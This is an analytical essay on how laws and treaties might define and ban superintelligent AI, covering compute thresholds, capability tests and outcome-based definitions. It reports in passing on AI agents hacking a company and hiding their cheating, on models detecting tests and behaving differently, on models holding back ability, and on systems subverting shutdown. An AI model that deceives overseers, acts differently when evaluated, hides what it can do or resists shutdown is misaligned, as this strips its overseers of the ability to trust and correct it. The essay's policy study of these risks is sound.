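Even the unit is a little ambiguous. The American laws count "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. (Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers can have a fractional part.) Developers nearly always train in floating point today, but on a literal reading of the AI Act, a developer who found a way to train mostly with integers would stay far below its limits. Neither wording accounts for precision. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit can roughly halve the time a training run takes without changing the number of operations counted.

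Distillation causes much larger disagreements. Suppose a developer has a large model of 10¹² parameters, which took 2.4×10²⁶ operations to train. The large model generates 5×10¹² tokens of text, and the developer trains a small model of 10¹⁰ parameters on that text. The small model's total depends on whether the count includes the operations used to generate the text and to train the large model.

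| What the count includes | Total for the small model | Highest limit passed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 3×10²³ | 10²³ (EU general-purpose models) |
| Its training and the writing of the text | 1.03×10²⁵ | 10²⁵ (EU systemic risk) |
| Both of these and the large model's training | 2.5×10²⁶ | 10²⁶ (American state laws and S.2938) |

An early text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered only those with a compute cost above $5 million, as the National Law Review reported. The final text has no distillation clause. The $5 million test would have left it unclear whether the small model was covered. At MIRI's rate of $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, that model costs about $300,000 counting only its own training, and about $10 million if the count includes writing the training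 text.

Developers can also reuse a model that somebody else trained. The RAISE Act counts the original training run towards a model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" the necessary compute itself. A company that downloads a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and improves it is therefore probably not covered, even though the model counts as a frontier model. S.2938, by contrast, covers anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model for commercial use. Neither text has a rule for merging, in which a developer averages the parameters of two similar models using almost no compute. If each model took 6×10²⁵ operations, the merged one might count as 6×10²⁵ or as 1.2×10²⁶.

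Another problem is repeated post-training. A company could improve a 10²⁵ model in four rounds of 10²⁴ operations each. Together the rounds exceed the European threshold of one third of the original compute, but the company never crosses it if officials count each round separately. To add the rounds up, officials need a training record that stays with the model as it passes between companies, and openly released models often come without one. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed number instead. As Pistillo and colleagues recount, it would have covered a fine-tuned version of a large model once the fine-tuning took 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A fixed number is easier to apply when nobody knows the original total, but it also needs a rule for adding up rounds.

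None of the laws in the table counts compute spent on using a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) calls this the loophole that researchers have identified most clearly and legislators have addressed least. In Ansari's illustration, a model that answers immediately might need 10²⁶ operations of training to reach some level of ability, while one that reasons at length or makes many attempts might reach it with 10²⁴.

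It has also become harder to say where training ends and use begins. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning may go to the model's attempts at its training tasks. Suppose a company's agents work for customers all year, and the company then trains its next model on records of that work. Someone has to decide whether the year's computation counts as training. S.2938 is unclear on this. It defines "computing power" to include the resources used to "deploy, and run" models, but its threshold applies only to the computing power with which a system "was trained".

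### Checking the total from outside

Current laws rely on developers to report their own training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check those reports. That may be tolerable when exceeding the threshold means having to publish a report. A ban gives developers much stronger reasons to hide a training run, so it matters whether an outsider could find the chips.

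Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, provided that nobody is trying to hide them. Such a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The time each would need to reach a given limit, at 40% of full speed, is:

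| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

A country could therefore break MIRI's ban in a month with a facility that satellites would probably miss, whereas a run of 10²⁷ operations needs a very large facility or a very long time. MIRI acknowledges that a cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which its treaty would require monitoring, probably can't be monitored reliably, and that it gave practicality little weight when choosing its numbers. The treaty also relies on tracking chips from the factory onward, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to work at any threshold because so few companies can make advanced chips. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's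 roughly 20 million AI chips might have no traceable owner.

### How long a limit lasts

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a much faster fall. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* cites an older, lower estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold fall in compute each year.

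How long a limit lasts depends on its safety margin, which is the compute a dangerous system would need today divided by the limit. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the limit lasts log(margin) ÷ log(3) years.

| Safety margin today | 1.7-fold fall a year | Threefold fall a year | Tenfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 8.9 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
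| 1,000 | 13.3 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The tenfold column only illustrates a faster fall. If a dangerous system would take 10²⁶ operations today, then at the middle rate it could be trained within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. MIRI expects its treaty to take effect one or two years after it was written. By then, the same rate would have cut the margin by a factor of three to nine. MIRI also says that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the margin is unknown.

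They reply that a country should respond as a driver would when heading towards a cliff in fog, by braking hard. They also expect the treaty's research restrictions to slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, since monitored runs could use only approved methods. They describe two remaining gambles: that 10²⁴ operations are too few to produce a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts, and that 10²² are too few even with methods somebody develops illegally afterwards. Both hopes are reasonable, but a compute limit that needs a research ban to stay effective is also subject to that ban's ambiguities.

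A government could instead lower the limit every year. But if the limit had to fall threefold each year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in about four years. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in 18 days, so the law would soon cover many ordinary projects.

The compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, according to Ansari, so it quadruples each year. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European limit is ten times lower, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. France and Germany had already asked for a higher limit to ease the burden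 on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

Some critics want compute limits to rise over time and others want them to fall, because they want the limits for different purposes. A limit meant to cover only the few largest models has to rise fourfold each year, while one meant to cover every model with some fixed dangerous ability has to fall by a factor of three each year. If both started at 10²⁵, after three years the first would be 6.4×10²⁶ and the second 3.7×10²³, more than 1,700 times lower. A reporting law can reasonably use the rising limit, since its purpose is to learn about new risks, but a ban on superintelligence has to use the falling one to keep covering every model with the banned ability.

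The falling price of AI is a poor guide to either figure. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That is the price of using a model, and it also reflects cheaper chips and more efficient operation. A developer can lower it by spending more on training, because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. The 13 therefore should not replace the three in the calculation above.

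### Compute as a first filter

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing. Small models were already beating much larger ones, and developers could improve a finished model without much further training. Tom Davidson and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that most of the post-training techniques they surveyed improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Two months after Hooker's paper, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning at length first, and other companies soon released similar models.

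Ansari's *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But a developer with better methods can usually apply them to a large run as well as a small one, so compute is probably still a good indicator of which of two models from the same year is more capable. It is a much weaker indicator of whether this year's small model is more dangerous than a large one from three years ago.

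Pistillo and colleagues accept most of these limitations. They propose using a threshold to select models for closer examination, with a way to update it. Heim, one of Pistillo's co-authors, had made a similar argument with Leonie Koessler in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They thought compute was the best available way to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but that it should not be the only basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take.

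This is a good reply to the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the later tests. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that a threshold misses dangerous models, since nobody examines a model below the threshold. The EU addresses this with a power to designate models below the limit. The reply also doesn't support MIRI's ban, which prohibits models above 10²⁴ operations without any later test, unless one of the treaty's exceptions applies. MIRI therefore has to defend the ban on grounds of caution.

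### Applying the limits to the small laboratory

The laboratory in the test case uses 5×10²² operations to train a downloaded model to run AI experiments. Suppose the download is gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that took about 5×10²⁴ operations to train, by MIRI's estimate. The new run is 1% of that. Even if the law counts the operations from both, the total is about a twentieth of 10²⁶, so neither the American state laws nor S.2938 applies. S.2938 could apply to the same small run if the downloaded model were itself above 10²⁶.

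Under the European rule, the laboratory's run falls below the threshold because it uses far less than a third of the original model's compute. But if the laboratory had picked an open model that posed no systemic risk and whose compute it couldn't be expected to know or estimate, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³, or 3.3×10²², and the same run would exceed it. In practice the laboratory may have no obligations as long as it keeps the model to itself, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

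MIRI's treaty would require advance approval for the run, because it uses more than 10²² FLOP, but would not ban it, because post-training becomes illegal only at 10²³. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in about three months. It falls below Miotti and colleagues' licensing limit of 10²⁵, but they would also require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. That requirement might well cover the laboratory.

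Once the model starts work, the compute limits restrict it even less. It might run a thousand small training experiments of 10²¹ operations each. Together they would use as much compute as the largest run that MIRI's treaty allows, but none would be large enough to need approval.

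## Setting a limit on what a model can do

A capability threshold might cover any model that can break into a well-defended computer network without help. People who want to ban or license AI are worried about what it might do, and a model's abilities are a closer proxy for that danger than its training compute. The rule would cover a model that can run a cyberattack even if it was cheap to train, but not a huge model that can only forecast the weather. Officials also wouldn't have to tighten the rule every year as training methods improve, because a model that can shut down a power grid is just as dangerous whether it took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations to train.

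### From a danger to a pass mark

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, in which they promise stronger precautions once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make a known kind of weapon. The higher one concerns novel weapons.

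Naming a harm is easier than testing whether a model can help someone cause it. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to choose substitute tasks. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial in which volunteers wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

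Somebody then has to decide what result counts as reaching the threshold. The model made the plans about two and a half times as good, but it isn't obvious whether that is "significant" help. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger precautions. Treating a doubtful result as a positive one creates a safety margin. A company can do this freely, because the main consequence is more work for itself. A licensing authority could also do it, by refusing a permit until the applicant shows that the model is below the threshold. A prosecutor can't, because a criminal court needs proof that the accused's model reached the threshold.

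The testers also have to bring out the model's best performance. A model that refuses to discuss weapons will score zero, which shows only that its safeguards worked during the test. Testers therefore try to use a version that doesn't refuse, and they give it tools, time and several attempts. Even then, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

A careful test can still measure the wrong thing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models of roughly the same generation as Opus 4 did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A model can apparently improve a written plan a great deal without helping a beginner much in the laboratory. However, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and newer models are more capable.

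Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. Outsiders will find that second judgement harder to check, because answers about a weapon that doesn't exist can't be marked against a correct one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

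### What the American bill covers

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI above a certain level of general ability. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* lists the bill as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The sponsors narrowed the central definition before they introduced the bill. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar published a summary covering any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of the same day (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) used the looser phrase "surpass human intelligence". The wording is narrower in the sponsors' release of 23 September (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation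 to Create New Federal Agency*) and in the bill itself, as Stan (2026) describes it in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| Text | Level of ability | Breadth | Easily modified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds humans | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Covered |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | None given | Not mentioned |
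| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds humans | "Most domains" | Not mentioned |
| Bill, as Stan describes it | Beats humans | Most domains or tasks | Not mentioned |

Suppose a tester divides human thought into ten domains, and a model is better than people in four, equal in two and worse in four. The summary would cover this model because it matches or exceeds people in six domains, which is arguably a broad range. The later wording would not, because the model exceeds people in only four domains, which isn't most.

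The words "or tasks" can change the answer again. Suppose the tester has 100 tasks, 60 in software and ten in each of four other domains. A model that beats people at every software task and nothing else wins on a majority of the tasks but in only one of the five domains. Applying the definition consistently would require an official list of domains and tasks.

The bill's second definition of superintelligence is based on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity. The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), including the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning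 sign to watch for. The sponsors' own documents of 3 September differ in a similar way. The press release says the bill would ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, while the summary says a new agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that a company could fix such a model and keep it.

Unlike the bill's permanent ban, its pause and licensing rules for "advanced" AI depend on the amount of computation used in training, which a company knows before it starts. According to Stan, the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that the department's rules would require them to submit plans before development and get final approval before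 public release.

### Whether today's models already qualify

On the day the sponsors announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said the company's Astra model could qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. If Brockman was right, Astra matched humans across a broad range of tasks, and the ban as summarized that day would have covered a model that already existed. The later wording would not ban a model just for matching people.

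Whether current models exceed people in most domains depends on which people they are compared with. AI systems have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, and they can answer questions across more of medicine, law and chemistry than any one person. On questions that take a few minutes, they would probably outperform the average adult in most domains. Matching professionals at their own jobs is much harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

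The precursor characteristics are a bigger problem for existing models. Reason's objection to the bill, which is based on the sponsors' own account of AI already in use, is strongest here. In their release of 23 September, the sponsors wrote that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating, which looks a lot like deceiving humans. If Opus 5.5 can help people make known biological weapons, as Anthropic's classification assumes, it is close to a plain reading of "uplift". Anthropic has safeguards against such requests, so whether the model meets the definition may depend on whether the law counts what a model can do with its safeguards or without them.

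Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* takes the milder view that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". That is probably right, but it leaves open whether the bill would prohibit the most capable ones.

S.2938, the earlier U.S. Senate bill, has a narrower definition. It uses "superintelligence" only for AI that has, or can easily be modified to have, every characteristic on a list. A model that can deceive people but lacks one of the other traits is therefore outside the definition. A developer might also avoid the definition by leaving one trait out of an otherwise dangerous system, although the clause about easy modification makes this harder.

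### Measuring general ability

Researchers have tried to replace phrases like "human cognitive performance" with something a tester can score. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, mathematics and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

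A legislator who adopted this scale would have an official list of domains. But the scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't distinguish a model that equals people from one that far exceeds them, and the American bill now depends on that distinction. The total score can also hide a dangerous ability, since a model with no long-term memory can score at most 90% but might still be very good at designing weapons.

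Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), deal with the question of which humans to compare against. They rank systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

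Morris and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system at the top level across a wide range of tasks. If "human" in the American bill means a typical skilled adult, the bill's limit is just above the bottom of this table, and if it means the best human alive, the limit is at the top. Morris and colleagues leave the tests for others to build, so a court using their scheme would know which question to ask but would not have the evidence to answer it.

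### Precursor skills in the British bill

ControlAI's bill also restricts particular skills that might lead to superintelligence. Clause 5 requires the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) to specify four "ASI precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological or nuclear weapons.

Under the British bill, a skill counts only if the AI system can exercise it "independently". People may supply resources or carry out the system's instructions, but no person may meaningfully direct the material steps. A model that makes a skilled hacker ten times faster therefore doesn't have the skill as long as the hacker stays in charge. The American bill's "uplift" and Anthropic's thresholds do count help given to a person, so the same test could easily produce opposite answers under the two bills.

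Ordinary software also has some of the skills. The money clause applies to any AI system that can independently control financial assets "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and it sets no minimum amount. The bill's definition of AI includes any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developer didn't fully specify, so a bank's automated trading program could qualify. The bank might argue that its traders keep meaningful control because they set the program's limits.

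Manipulation is difficult to test for another reason. The bill defines it as the ability to persuade people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, and testers can't ethically try that on volunteers. They would have to measure how well a model persuades people to do something harmless, then guess how far the result applies to harmful acts.

#### What counts as a material improvement

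Clause 13 of the bill makes developers take precautions to avoid "material" improvements in these skills, rather than setting a level the skills may not reach. An improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise in testing AI would consider it a "meaningful increase", based on the evidence reasonably available at the time. That last condition protects developers from being judged with hindsight.

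A rule based on improvement, with no minimum skill level, can cover harmless models. A small model that used to fail every hacking task and now manages one in ten has improved a lot but is no threat to anyone. The rule also needs a baseline, which the bill doesn't give. When a company trains a new model from scratch, an expert could compare it with the company's previous model, with the best model on sale, or with the untrained program, which had no skills.

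The definition of "material" applies only "for the purposes of this section", meaning clause 13, but clauses 7 and 8 also refer to a material improvement. Under clause 7, an activity designed to produce a material improvement counts as facilitating ASI. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing ASI, or of facilitating its development, when someone's work has led to a material improvement. A court would probably apply the clause 13 definition to both, though a defendant facing life in prison would have good reason to argue for a stricter one. The prosecutor would still have to show that the defendant ignored the risk or went ahead unreasonably.

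The precautions must include filtering training data, avoiding rewards for the listed skills, and managing other abilities likely to transfer to those skills. The last requirement could be the most expensive. A model that gets better at finding software faults can both repair and exploit them, so a developer might be unable to avoid a material improvement in hacking without limiting the model's programming ability, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Under the bill, the burden should be proportionate to the risk, and the Secretary of State must review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months. Neither provision settles what to do when the useful skill and the dangerous one are largely the same.

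### How much a test result can prove

Clause 13 lets the Secretary of State prescribe test methods and scores as evidence, but "not conclusive evidence", of a material improvement. A company could therefore pass every official test and still lose in court, so developers have less certainty than a fixed pass mark would give them. The caution seems sensible because current tests are not very reliable.

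A model's score on a test depends on how much computation it uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI when run on a limited budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The organisers had offered a prize to any system that reached 85% under their rules. If a law had set its limit at 85%, o3 would have been legal or illegal depending on how much computation the tester used. Tools such as a web browser or a code editor can also change scores, so a legal test would have to specify the computation and tools allowed, and officials would have to update those specifications as people found better ways to use the models.

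Chance also matters when a test has few tasks. If a model passes 52 tasks out of 100, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from about 42% to 62%. If the pass mark were 50%, this result would not prove to a criminal court's standard that the model's true rate was above it.

Good tests also become outdated quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared in November 2023, when experts in the relevant subjects scored 65% and GPT-4 scored 39%. OpenAI's o1 overtook the experts within a year. A law that banned models at "expert level" on GPQA would have banned o1, even though it is not considered a superintelligence today. Once most leading models score close to 100%, the test is no longer useful for comparing them.

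Even a test that still separates models may miss important differences. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when Epoch's staff graded the two models by hand on the organisation's own work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Under the British bill, two experts with relevant expertise and reasonable evidence could therefore disagree about such models. One could rely on the index and find no meaningful difference, while the other could rely on the graded work and find a large one.

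Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or they may behave differently when they detect a test. The replay tested behaviour, but a similar doubt applies to tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test might not use its full ability.

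High scores are usually stronger evidence than low ones. A model can hold back an ability, but it can't score well without that ability unless it has memorised answers that leaked into its training data, which testers can check for by writing new questions. This helps a prosecutor, who needs to prove that a model is above the limit, but a licensing authority has the harder task of deciding whether a low score means that the model is safe to release.

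### Knowing before training

A company could break the American ban before any test showed that it had built a superintelligence. Tom's Guide reports that the bill's prison sentences apply to certain people who violate it "recklessly". That limit would protect a developer who was honestly surprised from prison, but the model would already have been trained. Supporters of capability thresholds have three replies.

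Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can test each copy and stop if the results are alarming. But a half-trained model often can't follow instructions well enough for tests to measure what it can do. Testers may need to give each copy some post-training first, which takes time and money, and this quick post-training may be much less effective than the final version.

Forecasts from smaller models can also give some warning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But on another task, performance had fallen as models got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

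Long tasks are especially hard to forecast. If a task has n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is:

success = pⁿ

For a task with 50 steps, small gains in reliability produce a large jump:

| Success rate for each step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

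If a tester counts only finished tasks, a model's score can stay near zero and then leap, even though its underlying skill has improved steadily. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that many apparent leaps come from this all-or-nothing scoring. Forecasters can avoid the problem by measuring the separate steps. But if a legislator sets a threshold that depends on finishing the whole task, a model could go from far below it to above it in a single generation.

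The remaining option is to set the legal limit well below the dangerous level. In its first safety framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method. A model just under the limit at one test could get almost four times as much effective compute before the next. Davidson and colleagues estimate that later post-training can improve a model as much as a further fivefold to twentyfold increase would. To allow for both, the limit would have to be set at the ability a model reaches with between a twentieth and an eightieth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

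A margin that large would probably cover many useful models that nobody considers dangerous today. People who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic may accept that, but those who doubt it will see the same problem that critics see in compute thresholds, which is that they cover too many models. The margin reduces the risk of learning too late what a model can do, but it gives up much of the precision that made a limit on ability attractive.

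### Testing the small laboratory

The laboratory in the test case gives a downloaded model another 5×10²² operations of training so that the model can run AI experiments by itself. If the model is gpt-oss-120B, its original and added training total about half of the 10²⁵ operations at which the American pause begins, so the pause doesn't apply.

The permanent ban probably doesn't apply either, because running AI experiments is one kind of work and the definition requires most domains or tasks. If the training did produce a model that exceeded people in most domains, the company that published the original model might have broken the law too, even before the laboratory downloaded it. The 3 September summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the banned level, and this training run would cost about $50,000 at MIRI's rate of a million dollars for 10²⁴ operations.

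The precursor characteristics match the laboratory's aim more closely. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The laboratory's model arguably has the capacity to modify its own functions if it experiments on copies of itself, but if it trains only small, unrelated models, the laboratory can say that it is modifying those models rather than itself.

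The British bill treats AI research separately, as a banned objective, so it is not among the four skills named in clause 5. But the laboratory is training its model to write and debug code without supervision, which could easily make it better at breaking into computers. The staff would need to test the model's hacking ability before and after the training run. If an expert considered the increase meaningful, the law would presume that the staff's work had carried a substantial risk, even if they had never tried to teach the model to hack.

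## Defining the ban by purpose or outcome

A law can also ban any AI that could cause a specified disaster. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when somebody finds a more efficient way to train models, and a company can't avoid it by keeping its training runs just under 10²⁵ operations. It can also leave most AI alone, an advantage that Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, stresses in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He wants governments to prohibit autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control, but allow AI for defence and industry. He rejects the "pacing" of AI that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for, because he thinks slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction.

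Supporters of this approach can still use numbers. Miotti's own treaty proposal includes compute limits, and the British bill would make the largest suppliers of computing power record who uses it. But the bill sets no limit on training compute, so a good deal depends on the meaning of "ASI system".

### The British definition and its rivals

ControlAI first tried to define superintelligence in law through an amendment to another bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* described superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI then drafted a whole bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. He told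 the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Clause 3 of ControlAI's May 2026 draft describes AI in much the same way. It defines an ASI system as one that can cause serious damage to national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The clause makes no comparison with human intelligence. After the bill's introduction, Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quoted a version with "capability" instead of "capabilities". This difference probably doesn't matter, because in British statutes the singular normally includes the plural.

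MIRI has used two definitions. The treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines ASI as AI whose superhuman cognitive performance would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues defines it by comparison with humans. The American bill combines the two approaches. The bill's outcome definition covers any system able to plan and execute humanity's "destruction or disempowerment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

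| Text | What the system could do | Must it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's earlier amendment | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Yes |
| British bill, clause 3 | Seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the authorities | Not stated |
| MIRI's treaty, website version | Plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Not stated, but it must do the planning |
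| American bill, outcome definition | Plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Not stated, but it must do the planning |

The definition on MIRI's website sets a far higher bar than the British bill. A system that could bring down one government but not kill everybody would meet clause 3 of the bill but not MIRI's definition. MIRI's definition can be narrow because its treaty relies mainly on compute limits and a list of banned research. Under the British bill, someone could go to prison for life depending on how a court reads clause 3.

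That clause may reach systems that hardly anyone would call superintelligent. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, so part of the government temporarily couldn't do all of its job. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. An interruption to benefits is probably not "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", but the same tool might qualify if it were aimed at police control rooms. It might qualify even if a human hacker directed it, because clause 3 doesn't require the system to act independently, as clause 5 does.

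Military equipment is another awkward case. An adaptive jamming system that could blind British radar arguably meets the wording of clause 3. Because the bill also applies to the government, the Ministry of Defence would have to explain why the system can't damage national security.

Whether a system "can" do something also depends on its surroundings. A model on an isolated computer can't subvert anybody, but it might be able to with an internet connection. It could also come to count as an ASI system because the authorities had grown weaker, with no change to its code. Supporters of a rule aimed at the harm might accept this, since danger does depend on defences. But developers don't control how well the police protect their networks, and usually won't know.

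### Intention, design, capability and likelihood

A "functional" test can depend on the user's intent, the maker's purpose, capability or likely outcome, and British weapons law has an example of each. A kitchen knife carried in the street is an offensive weapon if the person carrying it intends to hurt someone. A knuckleduster is an offensive weapon whatever its owner intends, because its maker designed it to injure. An airgun's legal status depends partly on the maximum energy of its pellets as they leave the barrel. Anyone who maliciously sets off an explosion "likely to endanger life" commits a crime even if nobody is hurt. These tests need different evidence when applied to AI, and the British bill uses all of them.

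| Test | Likely evidence | Use in the British bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer intends | Messages, plans, pitches to investors | Intentional development (clause 7) |
| What the work is designed for | Training data, rewards, tools given to the model | "Activities designed to develop" ASI (clause 7) |
| What the system could do | Tests of the system | Definition of an ASI system (clause 3) |
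| What the work is likely to lead to | Forecasts, and warnings the developer received | Reckless development (clause 8) |

To commit the intentional offence in clause 7, a person must intentionally engage in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development. It isn't clear whether the person must also want a superintelligence to be developed. An engineer who maintains the cooling at a data centre intends to do her job, and her employer may have designed the project to produce a superintelligence. On the broader reading, that is enough even if she doesn't want the superintelligence herself. For facilitation, the bill is closer to this reading, because work designed to improve precursor skills or automate AI research is enough. A person may therefore commit the offence without ever having thought about superintelligence.

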